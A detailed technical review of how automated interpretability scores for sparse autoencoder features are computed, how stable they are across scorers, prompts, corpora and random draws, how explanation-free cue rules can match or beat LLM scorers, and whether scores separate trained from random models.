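For ordinary English explanations, a scorer would first have to find the matching texts. If one passage in 500 contains "stop", it would have to judge about 25,000 random passages to find 50 that do. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for detection with Llama 70B, that would cost about $1.50 per feature, 250 times as much as their usual test on 100 passages. A keyword search would be much cheaper, but it would miss passages that fit an explanation without using its words.

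Some mistakes in explanations don't show up in any existing text. Suppose a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the researchers' data. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses this example to show that the explanation "the token 'Tom'" would get a perfect score. Searching the data can't find a hard negative, which here would be "Tom" without "Hello" before it, so someone has to write one.

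A language model can write such texts from the explanation, and researchers can check whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 explanations, and a significant fraction of the explanations produced no texts that activated the feature. Some of these explanations may lack essential context, but the model may also have written poor examples. Tests that use generated texts have the opposite bias from tests that use random negatives. Oikarinen and colleagues found that they favour explanations that are too narrow, because the generated texts don't show what else activates the feature. If a feature is active on "stop" after both "don't" and "won't", every text written for "'stop' after 'don't'" will activate it, so the test won't show that the explanation leaves out "won't".

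## How much do scores depend on the scorer, the prompt and the sample?

Two teams can give the same feature different scores even if both use detection with equally hard negatives. They may use different explainers or scorers, prompt them differently, search different text collections, or draw different examples from the same collection. Even the wording of an explanation could affect the score.

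### Explainers and scorers

Paulo and colleagues changed the explainer and the scorer separately and compared the median scores. The simulation scores and human-written explanations cover only 100 features.

| Model | As explainer: fuzzing | As explainer: detection | As explainer: simulation | As scorer: fuzzing | As scorer: detection | As scorer: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
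| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 | – | – | – |

Replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B as either explainer or scorer raises the fuzzing score by 0.06 and the detection score by 0.04. Claude does about as well as Llama 70B on both scores. (Llama 8B's fuzzing and detection figures, including the quartiles, are identical in the two roles, so one pair may have been copied by mistake.) People's explanations scored no better than Llama 70B's on fuzzing and detection but clearly better on simulation, so whether people look like better explainers depends on the score used.

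A gap of 0.06 is large compared with the differences researchers use these scores to find. With Llama 70B as both explainer and scorer, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for a dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.73 for one of 16,000. A team that scored the larger dictionary with Llama 8B would probably get about 0.70. If it compared that with the published 0.73 for the smaller dictionary, it might conclude that smaller dictionaries are easier to interpret.

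Simulation is the hardest of the three tasks and the one where Claude was a better scorer than Llama 70B. Claude's simulation scores also agreed more with the other scores. On the same 100 features, the rank correlation between fuzzing and simulation was 0.69 with Llama as the simulator and 0.75 with Claude. Some of the disagreement between scores therefore seems to come from weak scorers rather than from what the tasks measure. For embedding scoring, however, a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results to a 400-million-parameter one.

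Medians don't show whether two scorers favour the same features. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports that two scorers can also differ in accuracy on the same stored items.

According to a review of earlier work by van der Ben and colleagues, Puri and colleagues also found in *FADE* that larger explainers write better descriptions and get higher scores. Puri and colleagues found lower scores for larger dictionaries and for later layers, whereas Paulo and colleagues found higher scores for larger dictionaries and the lowest scores in the earliest layers. The two teams used different scores, and that choice may be enough to reverse the result.

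### Prompts

Paulo and colleagues show the explainer each text in full, with markers around the active tokens and a list of their activations underneath. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) had used a similar format in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, an early study of how the explainer's prompt affects the result.

Small changes to this prompt had little effect on the scores. Leaving out the activations lowered the median fuzzing and detection scores by 0.01 each. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not help and lowered the embedding score from 0.68 to 0.65. The number of examples mattered more. The fuzzing score rose from 0.73 with 10 examples to 0.76 with 40, then fell to 0.75 with 60.

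Taking the examples from the whole activation range instead of the top raised the fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77 but lowered the embedding score from 0.70 to 0.68. Tuning a prompt to raise one score may therefore lower another. Paulo and colleagues suggest that Claude might have written better explanations than Llama 70B if they had optimised the prompt for Claude, so their comparison of explainers partly depends on the prompt.

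Much less is known about the scorer's prompt. Van der Ben and colleagues report that prompt construction and the inclusion of worked examples both affected the results in *FADE*. But neither they nor Paulo and colleagues varied only the scoring prompt, so their experiments don't show how large its effect is.

The detection prompt used by Paulo and colleagues is some reason to test whether wording affects scores. The scorer has to decide which texts possess a feature, but the instructions call for a 1 if a sentence is "correctly labeled", and detection texts have no labels. The phrase fits fuzzing, where some tokens are marked, and it also appears in the fuzzing prompt. A capable scorer can probably infer the task from the worked examples provided, but a weaker one may be confused.

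A scoring prompt can change what a score measures. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the usual token-by-token simulation, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text. If they used that prompt, their simulation score measures something different from the one Bills and colleagues devised. It would also be noisier, because it rests on far fewer predictions.

### Scoring the same features again

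A median can stay the same while the score of every single feature changes. To see how steady the individual scores are, van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly and changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They used one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, texts of 32 tokens, and four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Most experiments covered about 250 features. The team compared:

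- four corpora (the Pile, a collection of web pages called C4, Wikipedia, and code from GitHub);
- five random draws of ten examples from each feature's 100 strongest;
- two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini;
- each original explanation with three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was always the scorer.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

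ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose the variance between features is 0.01 and repeated scores of a single feature have a variance of 0.03. The ICC is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25, so three quarters of the variance is noise. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values of at least 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor. An estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero if repeated scores of one feature are no more alike than scores of different features.

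Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

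Rewording an explanation had little effect on its simulation and detection scores. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, and a model may be unusually good at interpreting its own rewordings. But when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

Fuzzing did badly even here, and van der Ben and colleagues conclude that it responds to surface wording instead of meaning. A simpler explanation may be that their scorer was mostly guessing, which would make its scores inconsistent whatever the wording. Their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76. The result is a good reason to distrust this version of fuzzing, but not necessarily a version that performs better.

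The low values for redrawn examples are the most worrying, because a score shouldn't depend on which ten of a feature's strongest texts were drawn. One Pythia feature received nearly the same explanation in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Since the explanation hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the differences to the test texts. Checking whether explanations are similar therefore doesn't work as a quick test of whether scores are stable.

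Chance differences between single features probably don't fully explain the variation between draws. In the five draws for Pythia, the average simulation score over all features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If the noise were independent across features, it would mostly cancel out over more than 200 of them, and the averages would be nearly equal. For Apertus, a different model with a different SAE, the five averages were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. This nearly identical pattern suggests that something shared by a whole draw moved all the scores together. For example, a random seed might have picked texts from the same positions in every feature's list. Whatever the cause, comparing two SAEs on the same draw would remove much of this effect.

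### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The average detection score, unlike the average simulation score, barely changed between draws. It stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 for Pythia and was 0.60 every time for Apertus. But the ranking of features can change even when the average doesn't, for example if one feature falls from 0.7 to 0.6 while another rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

To measure how much the rankings changed, van der Ben and colleagues took the ten best features from each draw and compared the overlap of these lists with the overlap expected by chance:

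overlap = features on both lists / features on at least one list

For simulation, detection and purity, the lists of the ten best features from different draws overlapped only 0.8 to 2.2 times as much as expected by chance. Two random lists of ten from 240 features share 0.4 features on average, so even 2.2 times that is less than one shared feature. For fuzzing, two or three of the ten reappeared. When only the wording changed, nine of the ten best detection features for Pythia stayed on the list.

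The top-scoring features can change even when the ICC is high. When the explainer changed, detection scores had an ICC of 0.75 for Pythia and 0.85 for Apertus, but the two top-ten lists shared only about one feature for Pythia and two or three for Apertus. This matters to anyone who uses scores to pick a few clear features for steering or display in a paper.

Part of the instability comes from how coarse the test is. With ten activating texts, ten random ones and yes-or-no answers, a detection score can only change in steps of 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of scores across features in the redrawing experiment. Many features probably tied near the top, so the order in which the software listed them may have decided which made the top ten. Using more test texts per feature would reduce these ties.

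The ICC is also low whenever features differ little, even if each feature's score is fairly steady. For detection on Apertus, the ICC was 0.93 when the wording changed but 0.07 when the examples were redrawn, because the features' scores differed much less in the second experiment. The standard deviation across features was about 0.16 in the wording experiment and 0.05 in the redrawing experiment. Together with the ICCs, these figures imply that a typical feature's score varied by about 0.04 when the wording changed and about 0.05 when the examples were redrawn, so redrawing was hardly noisier than rewording.

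The same calculation gives a similar result for detection on Pythia, but not for simulation. For simulation, a typical score varied by about 0.12 when the wording changed and by about 0.36 when the examples changed, though part of the 0.36 comes from shifts that affected whole draws.

### When the corpus changes

A low ICC across corpora can reflect real differences between the corpora rather than unreliable scoring. A feature may be easier to explain on code than on Wikipedia, much as the BERT neurons showed different patterns in different datasets. Some features can't be scored on every corpus. Of the Pythia features, 258 were active on the Pile sample, but only 215 were active on the Wikipedia sample.

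Van der Ben and colleagues accept this but argue it can't be the whole explanation, because scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar general web text. Their evidence is thin. They say the overlap between the top-ten lists for these two corpora was 0.68 times the chance level for both models, but 0.68 is also their average across all four corpora for Pythia, and the corresponding figure for Apertus is 0.97. The Pile also contains many scientific papers, so the two corpora may be less alike than the argument requires.

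Paulo and colleagues found only small differences in median scores between the Pile and the web collection they normally used, but similar medians don't show whether the same features scored well on both.

A feature's label can also change with the corpus while its score stays high. The explainer described one Apertus feature as headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub code. The simulation scores, each measured on the corpus the explanation came from, were 0.68, 0.77, 0.82 and 0.82. All four are good scores by the usual standards, but the explanations have almost nothing in common.

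### Do pipeline choices outweigh SAE design?

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs for each model: a standard SAE; BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations; and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the design and how much from the corpus, draw, explainer and wording.

For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variation in scores, the corpus for 38%, the explainer for 5%, the wording for 4% and the SAE design for 2%. The paper's main text gives 59% for the draw, but the conclusion is the same. For the other scores and for Apertus, SAE design accounted for at most 3%, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. All these percentages exclude variation between features, and they are approximate because the team did not test every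 combination of choices.

The second comparison used Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The largest difference on Pythia was a d of 0.44 on simulation, where Matryoshka scored lower than the standard SAE. On fuzzing, the same two designs differed by 0.01.

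The team describes all the differences on Apertus as small, but BatchTopK had an average detection score of 0.700 and Matryoshka 0.619, which is not a small difference given the reported standard deviations (d of about 0.7). The gap may still not come from the designs themselves, because the same BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.694 in the corpus experiment and 0.617 in the explainer experiment, with nominally the same corpus, explainer and scorer. Some unreported difference, such as which features qualified for each experiment, could therefore produce a gap about as large.

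There is a more basic problem with comparing the percentages. On Pythia, average detection scores varied by similar amounts across corpora (0.655 to 0.688) and across designs (0.657 to 0.678), yet the corpus supposedly accounts for 60% of the variation and the design for 1%. This is probably because the corpus figure includes variation in individual features' scores. Features from different SAEs can't be matched with each other, so designs can be compared only by their averages, which are less noisy the more features they include. If each feature's score is off by about 0.1 at random, the average over 1,000 features is off by only about 0.003.

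Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect differences in pipelines rather than SAE designs. This is convincing when the papers used different pipelines. The problem may be worse than they found, since they kept the scorer fixed and tested only one layer per model. But their results don't rule out using one fixed pipeline to compare two SAEs.

### How repeatable is the SAEBench score?

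Chanin tested a fixed pipeline by running SAEBench's automated interpretability score five times, with different random seeds, on each of four public SAEs. Each run averaged scores over 1,000 features.

| SAE | Average score | Standard deviation over five runs | Standard deviation with the same features each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features | 0.820 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
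| GPT-2 Small, 32,000 features | 0.868 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 features | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The averages are very repeatable. Chanin calculates the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be chance, at the usual 5% level:

smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × standard deviation

For the first SAE, the smallest reliable difference with one run is about 0.016. The two Gemma dictionaries differ by 0.019, so one run of each would only just be enough to tell them apart. The runs for all four SAEs cost about $30 in language model fees, so repeating them is affordable. By Chanin's formula, averaging five runs per SAE would reduce the smallest reliable difference to about 0.006.

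This threshold applies only if the scorer, prompts and corpus stay the same, and it doesn't account for randomness in SAE training. To study that randomness, Chanin trained several SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and scored them at many points during training. The automated score rose as training went on, as a quality measure should, and Chanin lists it among the SAEBench measures worth reporting by default.

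It was less good at distinguishing SAEs. For four deliberately different SAEs, the differences between their average scores were 1.8 times as large as the random variation from one point in training to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error and between 5.4 and 6.6 for the best measure that doesn't depend on reconstruction. Chanin says that choosing the better SAE from a single point in training is "roughly a coin flip" for measures with such low ratios. This seems too pessimistic for a ratio of 1.8. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the better of two such SAEs would score higher about 84% of the time.

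The harder test used four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one setting, each trained three times from different random starts. This is closer to the comparison researchers make when they propose a small improvement. Only seven of the 34 scores Chanin examined differed between the settings by more than chance, and the automated interpretability score was not one of them.

Even a repeatable score can miss flaws in an SAE. Chanin shuffled the directions of one SAE among its features, so that each feature kept its activations but had the wrong direction. Steering with such a feature would push the model towards some other concept, yet the automated score stayed at 0.790 because it depends only on when features are active. Chanin could check several other measures against artificial data with known true features, but not a score based on explanations, because artificial features have no English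 meaning to explain.

### Checking and reporting stability

Van der Ben and colleagues propose running a "Stability Check" before interpreting a difference in scores. The check repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one factor, preferably the random draw, because it is easy to repeat and often causes the most instability. The scores pass if their intraclass correlation (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the lists of best features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. They describe passing as a minimum condition for reliable comparisons that does not guarantee the scores are valid.

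The overlap threshold is very lenient. With 250 features and lists of ten, twice the chance level means that the lists share less than one feature on average. Detection on Pythia passes this part of the check at 2.09 times chance, even though almost none of its ten best features reappear. Someone who needs particular features would need much more overlap. The ICC threshold, however, can be too strict for comparing only the averages of two SAEs, for which Chanin's smallest reliable difference is more relevant.

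They also propose that every paper with automated scores should report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus;
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them;
- the number of independent draws;
- the name and version of the explainer;
- at least one measure of stability.

The list doesn't include the scorer or its prompt, although changing the scorer alone shifted the median fuzzing score by 0.06 in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues. A paper could therefore meet every requirement and still omit information readers need to compare its scores with those in other papers.

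## Can a high score be earned without reading the explanation?

Test items can give away their own answers. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) documents a well-known case in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their wording often hinted at the correct label. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, one worker wrote a contradiction by saying that she is "not" taking money for them. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses still labelled many of them correctly.

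In the December 2026 preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen looked for the same problem in automated interpretability. Here the explanation corresponds to the premise, and the patterns come from the software that builds the test items. It determines where to cut each passage, which tokens to mark and how many passages to take from the top of the activation range. Varying the corpus or the explainer, as van der Ben and colleagues did, can't reveal a cue that is present in every version of the test.

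### The proposed standard

An explanation-free rule answers a test item based on how the software built the item. The rule can use token positions, which tokens are marked and which passage each token belongs to, but not the explanation or the words of the text. One example is "Answer yes if the ninth token is marked."

Chen proposes to count a score as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions on the same items:

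score with the real explanation > best score of any explanation-free rule

score with a shuffled explanation ≤ best score of any explanation-free rule

Suppose a scorer gets 0.90 with the correct explanation and 0.85 with a shuffled one, meaning an explanation that belongs to a different feature. Most of its success would then have to come from something in the items rather than from the explanation, even if the best rule that ignores the explanation gets only 0.70.

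The condition about the real explanation is so strict that a scorer can fail it while ignoring all cues and relying only on the explanation. Such a scorer would fail with a score of 0.84 on items where a rule gets 0.97. Failing therefore means that the score alone can't show whether the explanation was any good, but it doesn't prove that the scorer used cues.

### Counting the marks

In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen analysed 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia has stored for 500 random features of a GPT-2 Small dictionary. A run normally has 20 activating excerpts and five non-activating ones, each 17 tokens long. The software marks the two kinds differently:

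- In an activating excerpt, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum.
- For the non-activating excerpts, it counts all active tokens in the activating excerpts, however weak, and takes the average per excerpt. It rounds this up and marks that many tokens in each non-activating excerpt.

Suppose every activating excerpt has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens and zeros elsewhere. Only the 10 reaches the threshold, so these excerpts get one mark each. The non-activating excerpts get three marks each, because the activating excerpts have three active tokens. In the stored runs, activating excerpts average 1.9 marks and the others average 3.6. This doesn't match how Neuronpedia describes the score, with the same proportion of highlighted tokens in both kinds of excerpt.

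In one stored run for feature 24047, every non-activating excerpt has two marks and every activating excerpt has one. A scorer that answers yes unless an excerpt has two marks would get all 25 items right without reading the explanation.

Across the 1,001 runs, this count rule averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.812, on 500 runs each.

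The comparison favours the rule because Chen gives it the number of marks in the non-activating excerpts. The software computes that number from the true activations, and the scorer never receives it. Chen therefore also tried rules that don't use this number, and the table gives their balanced accuracy.

| Rule | GPT-2, first 500 features | GPT-2, 500 held-out features | Gemma 2 2B, 27 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
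| Yes unless the item has the non-activating number of marks (told the number) | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Yes if the item has fewer marks than the highest count in the run | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Yes if the marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| Yes unless the item has the run's most common number of marks | 0.173 | – | 0.442 |
| Stored language model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

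Chen thought of the last three rules after seeing the data, so their first results are too optimistic. But the highest-count and span rules did almost as well in a preregistered test on 500 new features. The question is still open on Gemma, where the highest-count rule scored 0.044 above the stored scorers, with an interval from −0.134 to 0.171, and the span rule scored below them.

The most-common-count rule failed badly on GPT-2, probably because most items in a run are activating, so they usually have the most common count and the rule rejects them. A scorer would have to know whether the most common count indicates activating or non-activating items. It also sees only five items at a time, so it can't find the highest count in the run. The span rule needs only one excerpt and would be the easiest for a scorer to pick up.

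Chen also rebuilt the items that EleutherAI's current software, delphi, produces, and found a different cue. Delphi always marks the same position in a non-activating text, while only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. Checking that one position distinguishes activating from non-activating texts with a balanced accuracy of 0.978. SAEBench doesn't have this problem, because it uses detection, where the texts have no marks.

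### The position of the peak

Neuronpedia also cuts its GPT-2 excerpts around the feature's strongest activation, which falls on the ninth of the 17 tokens in 91.3% of the activating excerpts. In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token. A rule that predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all others has an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

Chen derives this rule's score for the simple case in which a feature is active only on middle tokens:

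r = √( (1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²) )

Here π is the share of tokens in the middle, or 1/17, and κ is the standard deviation of the middle tokens' activations divided by their mean. If 20 excerpts have the same activation in the middle and five have none, κ² is 0.25 and r is √(0.941 / 1.191), or about 0.89. The formula does not include the explanation. Real features score lower because they are also active on other tokens and their peaks vary in strength.

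The cropping also affects fuzzing. The middle token, which is the ninth, is nearly always marked in activating excerpts and almost never in non-activating ones. The rule "Answer yes if the ninth token is marked" scores 0.979. Much of this is accidental, because the software draws the wrong marks with the same random seed every time, and the resulting positions happen to miss the middle. With freshly drawn positions, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the stored scorers in only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

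In the Gemma runs, where texts are 127 tokens long and the peak can fall anywhere, the simulation rule scores 0.003. So this cue comes from one dictionary's pages all cropping their texts the same way, and other stored runs don't have it.

### The order of the passages

OpenAI's neuron files list the five strongest passages first, so a rule can identify them by their order alone, without using the explanation. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for every other token. The rule's average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, and the rule did better on 287 of the 400 neurons.

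GPT-4 could not have used this cue, because it never saw the order of the passages. But the rule shows how much of a simulation score can come from knowing which passages have strong activations, without knowing which tokens in them matter. Someone who knew only each passage's true average activation would score 0.288.

The correlation can be split into these two kinds of knowledge:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

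In this formula, r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. An explanation such as "texts about baseball" can legitimately raise the second term by picking out the right passages. But a single pooled score doesn't show whether the scorer could also find the right words.

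### An available cue need not be a used cue

Researchers in natural language inference had this argument earlier. The language model RoBERTa could correctly label 70% of the items in one dataset from the hypothesis alone, and 91% when it also had the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether the model mostly ignores premises by editing 600 examples from this dataset and a related one. They kept the sentence containing the cue unchanged and edited its context so that a different answer became correct.

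A model that relied on the cue would have kept its old answer after an edit. RoBERTa gave the correct new answer at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% of the time for the eighth. Although the cues were enough to solve many items, the model still used the context for most of them.

Chen ran a similar test on fuzzing by changing only the marks. Chen gave each non-activating excerpt the marks of an activating one, so that mark-counting and the middle-token rule each scored about 0.50. Chen then ran Llama 3.1 70B on both the original and changed versions. Its balanced accuracy changed by −0.001 (interval −0.005 to 0.003). If Llama had been relying on the number or position of the marks, it should have done clearly worse on the changed version.

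Google has retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, so this test used Gemma 3 27B instead. Gemma's accuracy rose by 0.028, whereas losing a useful cue would have lowered it. This result is less reliable than Llama's because the software couldn't read the format of a quarter of Gemma's replies.

The stored verdicts are some evidence that Gemini used the position of the marks. It accepted activating excerpts with an unmarked middle 24 percentage points less often than other activating excerpts in the same run. These excerpts may be harder to judge. Llama's stored verdicts on the same items are some evidence against this, because its acceptance rates differed by only 4 points, which could be chance. But in the new run, Llama accepted the excerpts with an unmarked middle 9 points less often. Neither scorer's stored verdicts suggest that it counted marks.

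Another check is to score random explanations. Paulo and colleagues found that these score 0.51 on fuzzing and detection and −0.02 on simulation. If a scorer could succeed by using cues in the test items alone, random explanations should have scored higher, provided the items had such cues. But this check can miss a scorer that uses cues only when the explanation fits. A scorer that rejects every item when the explanation doesn't fit will get 0.5, even if it would use the marks to settle doubtful cases when the explanation does fit.

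Training a scorer on such items would be riskier. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on the stored excerpts. It scored 0.526 with explanations and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without them. The model trained without explanations could still read the excerpts, so it may have learned both where the peak usually is and which words tend to activate features.

### Scores on clean passages

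Chen removed the position cue by running GPT-2 Small on web text and cutting out 64-token passages, with the peak at a random place in each. Each of 49 features normally had five activating and five random passages. The middle-token rule now scored 0.003.

The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that assigns probabilities to a given list of answers instead of writing text. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of research on such models, notes that Jev's architecture and training data are not public. It also cites a test in which 4 of 510 answers changed when the researchers repeated identical requests. Chen uses Jev to show that a scorer can meet the standard, but does not recommend Jev.

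On the clean passages, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The real explanation scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. Most of the score, 0.285, came from ranking tokens within a passage. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model than the stored Llama scorer, got 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So these scorers use the explanations, and the explanations contain information about the features.

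Jev's average on the stored excerpts was higher, at 0.478, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the clean passages. That looks like the effect of the position cue. But the clean passages are also almost four times as long, so Chen cut the same occurrences of 43 features in four ways:

| | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in the middle | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Peak at a random place | 0.471 | 0.385 |

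Length changed the score by 0.084, while centring the peak lowered it slightly. At least for Jev, centred peaks explain little of the higher score on the stored excerpts, even though a rule that uses only the peak's position can score 0.73.

### Have the cues distorted published comparisons?

A cue that raises scores distorts comparisons mainly when it helps some features or dictionaries more than others.

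Chen could test one published gap between dictionaries. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, the larger Gemma 2 9B dictionary beat the smaller one on fuzzing by 0.03. On items that Chen rebuilt for these dictionaries, the count rule scored 0.028 higher on the smaller one. A scorer that followed this cue would therefore have narrowed the published gap. Removing the mark cues changed Llama's gap by only 0.004.

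In Chen's run, Llama scored the smaller dictionary slightly higher with both kinds of marks, though the differences could be due to chance. The result means only that the marks didn't produce the gap in Llama's scores. It doesn't confirm the published order or show which dictionary is easier to explain.

Chen also tested whether the position cue changes how individual features rank. Jev's scores for the 49 features on stored excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on clean passages and 0.512 with the scores of the middle-token rule. Under a criterion fixed in advance, the cue would count as harmful if the second correlation was clearly higher than the first. The second correlation was lower, so the test did not show harm.

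That is weak reassurance, because nobody yet knows whether the test would detect a cue that did reorder features. When Chen planted a position cue in real passages by repeating the middle token, the test never reported harm in 200 attempts, even when every feature's passages contained the cue. But the cue had raised the scores while hardly changing their order, so there was little harm to detect.

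On the stored GPT-2 items, a fuzzing score of 0.84 isn't enough to show that an explanation is good, because a rule that ignores the explanation scores higher. This is a problem with interpreting absolute scores. The study doesn't show that any published ranking of features or dictionaries is wrong.

### How far the findings reach

Chen found large numbers of stored runs only for the GPT-2 dictionary. A search of 21 other dictionaries and 3,000 more Gemma features found only one more run. The Gemma results come from 12 features, and the test with matched marks covers one pair of dictionaries and one of the two original scorers.

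Neuronpedia stores the scorers' verdicts but not the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them. The rebuilt marks seem sound, because when Chen ran a fixed version of the scoring software on all 2,030 stored runs in the study, it produced the same marks on every item and reproduced the stored order of the items. The version Neuronpedia used is unknown.

The standard of beating every explanation-free rule is also limited, because it can only cover rules that somebody has tried. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) makes this point about natural language inference. Researchers tend to regard an item as hard when a classifier fails on it without the premise, but a model that saw the hypothesis and one additional word solved 15% of such items. Chen's work on delphi gives an even clearer example. When the texts are centred, the rule that checks the usual marked position falls to 0.491,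 which looks like a clean test, but checking another position that delphi regularly marks still gives 0.994.

### Four recommended checks

Chen recommends that benchmarks do the following:

- report the best explanation-free rule next to every score;
- cut passages at random places, and keep the marker that opens a text when computing activations;
- draw the marks on non-activating texts from the same distribution as those on activating texts;
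- report the within-passage part of a simulation score separately.

The opening marker is easy to overlook. When Chen recomputed activations on the stored excerpts, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.082 without the marker and 0.978 with it. Without the marker, the first word of the excerpt takes up most of the dictionary's activation, so the scorer would be predicting an artefact.

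Matched marks take little extra work. The 2025 study *Semantic Regexes* already copies the pattern of marks from activating texts onto random ones. Matching only the average number isn't enough, which is a weakness of the first version of fuzzing that EleutherAI described in 2024. If activating texts have one or three marks equally often and the others always have two, the averages are equal, but counting marks still gives every answer away. Chen proves that the best possible rule based on marks has

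balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions of marks are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In this example TV is 1, so the best rule is perfect. Only identical distributions bring it down to guessing.

The recommendations leave out the shuffled explanation, although it is half of the proposed standard. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 70B, fuzzing 1,000 features a second time with shuffled explanations would cost only about seven dollars.

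## Do the scores tell a trained model from a random one?

A feature can have an accurate explanation that the scorer uses properly and still have nothing to do with what the language model learned. To check for this, researchers compute the same score on a random baseline, such as a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing from text. If the random model's features score about as well as a trained model's, a high score is not evidence that an SAE has found something learned. The trained model's features could still be meaningful, but the scores would not distinguish them from the random model's.

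### A shuffled one-layer model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran this test by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and training an SAE on the result. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or LaTeX (a typesetting language), and the team could not find interpretations that made much sense.

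The trained model's features received higher human ratings, but the shuffled model's features had the higher median score on the automated simulation test. The team traced this to single-token features, meaning those where the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from the top interval. The shuffled model had more of them, and they responded to their token even at the weakest activations, so an explanation such as "the token 'file'" was very easy to apply. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

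A trained model and a random one can have nearly the same average score even when their features are very different. Suppose 40% of a trained model's features are single-token features that score 0.95, and the other 60% respond to broader contexts and score 0.80. The average is 0.86. If 80% of a random model's features are single-token features that score 0.95, and the other 20% are uninterpretable and score 0.55, its average is 0.87.

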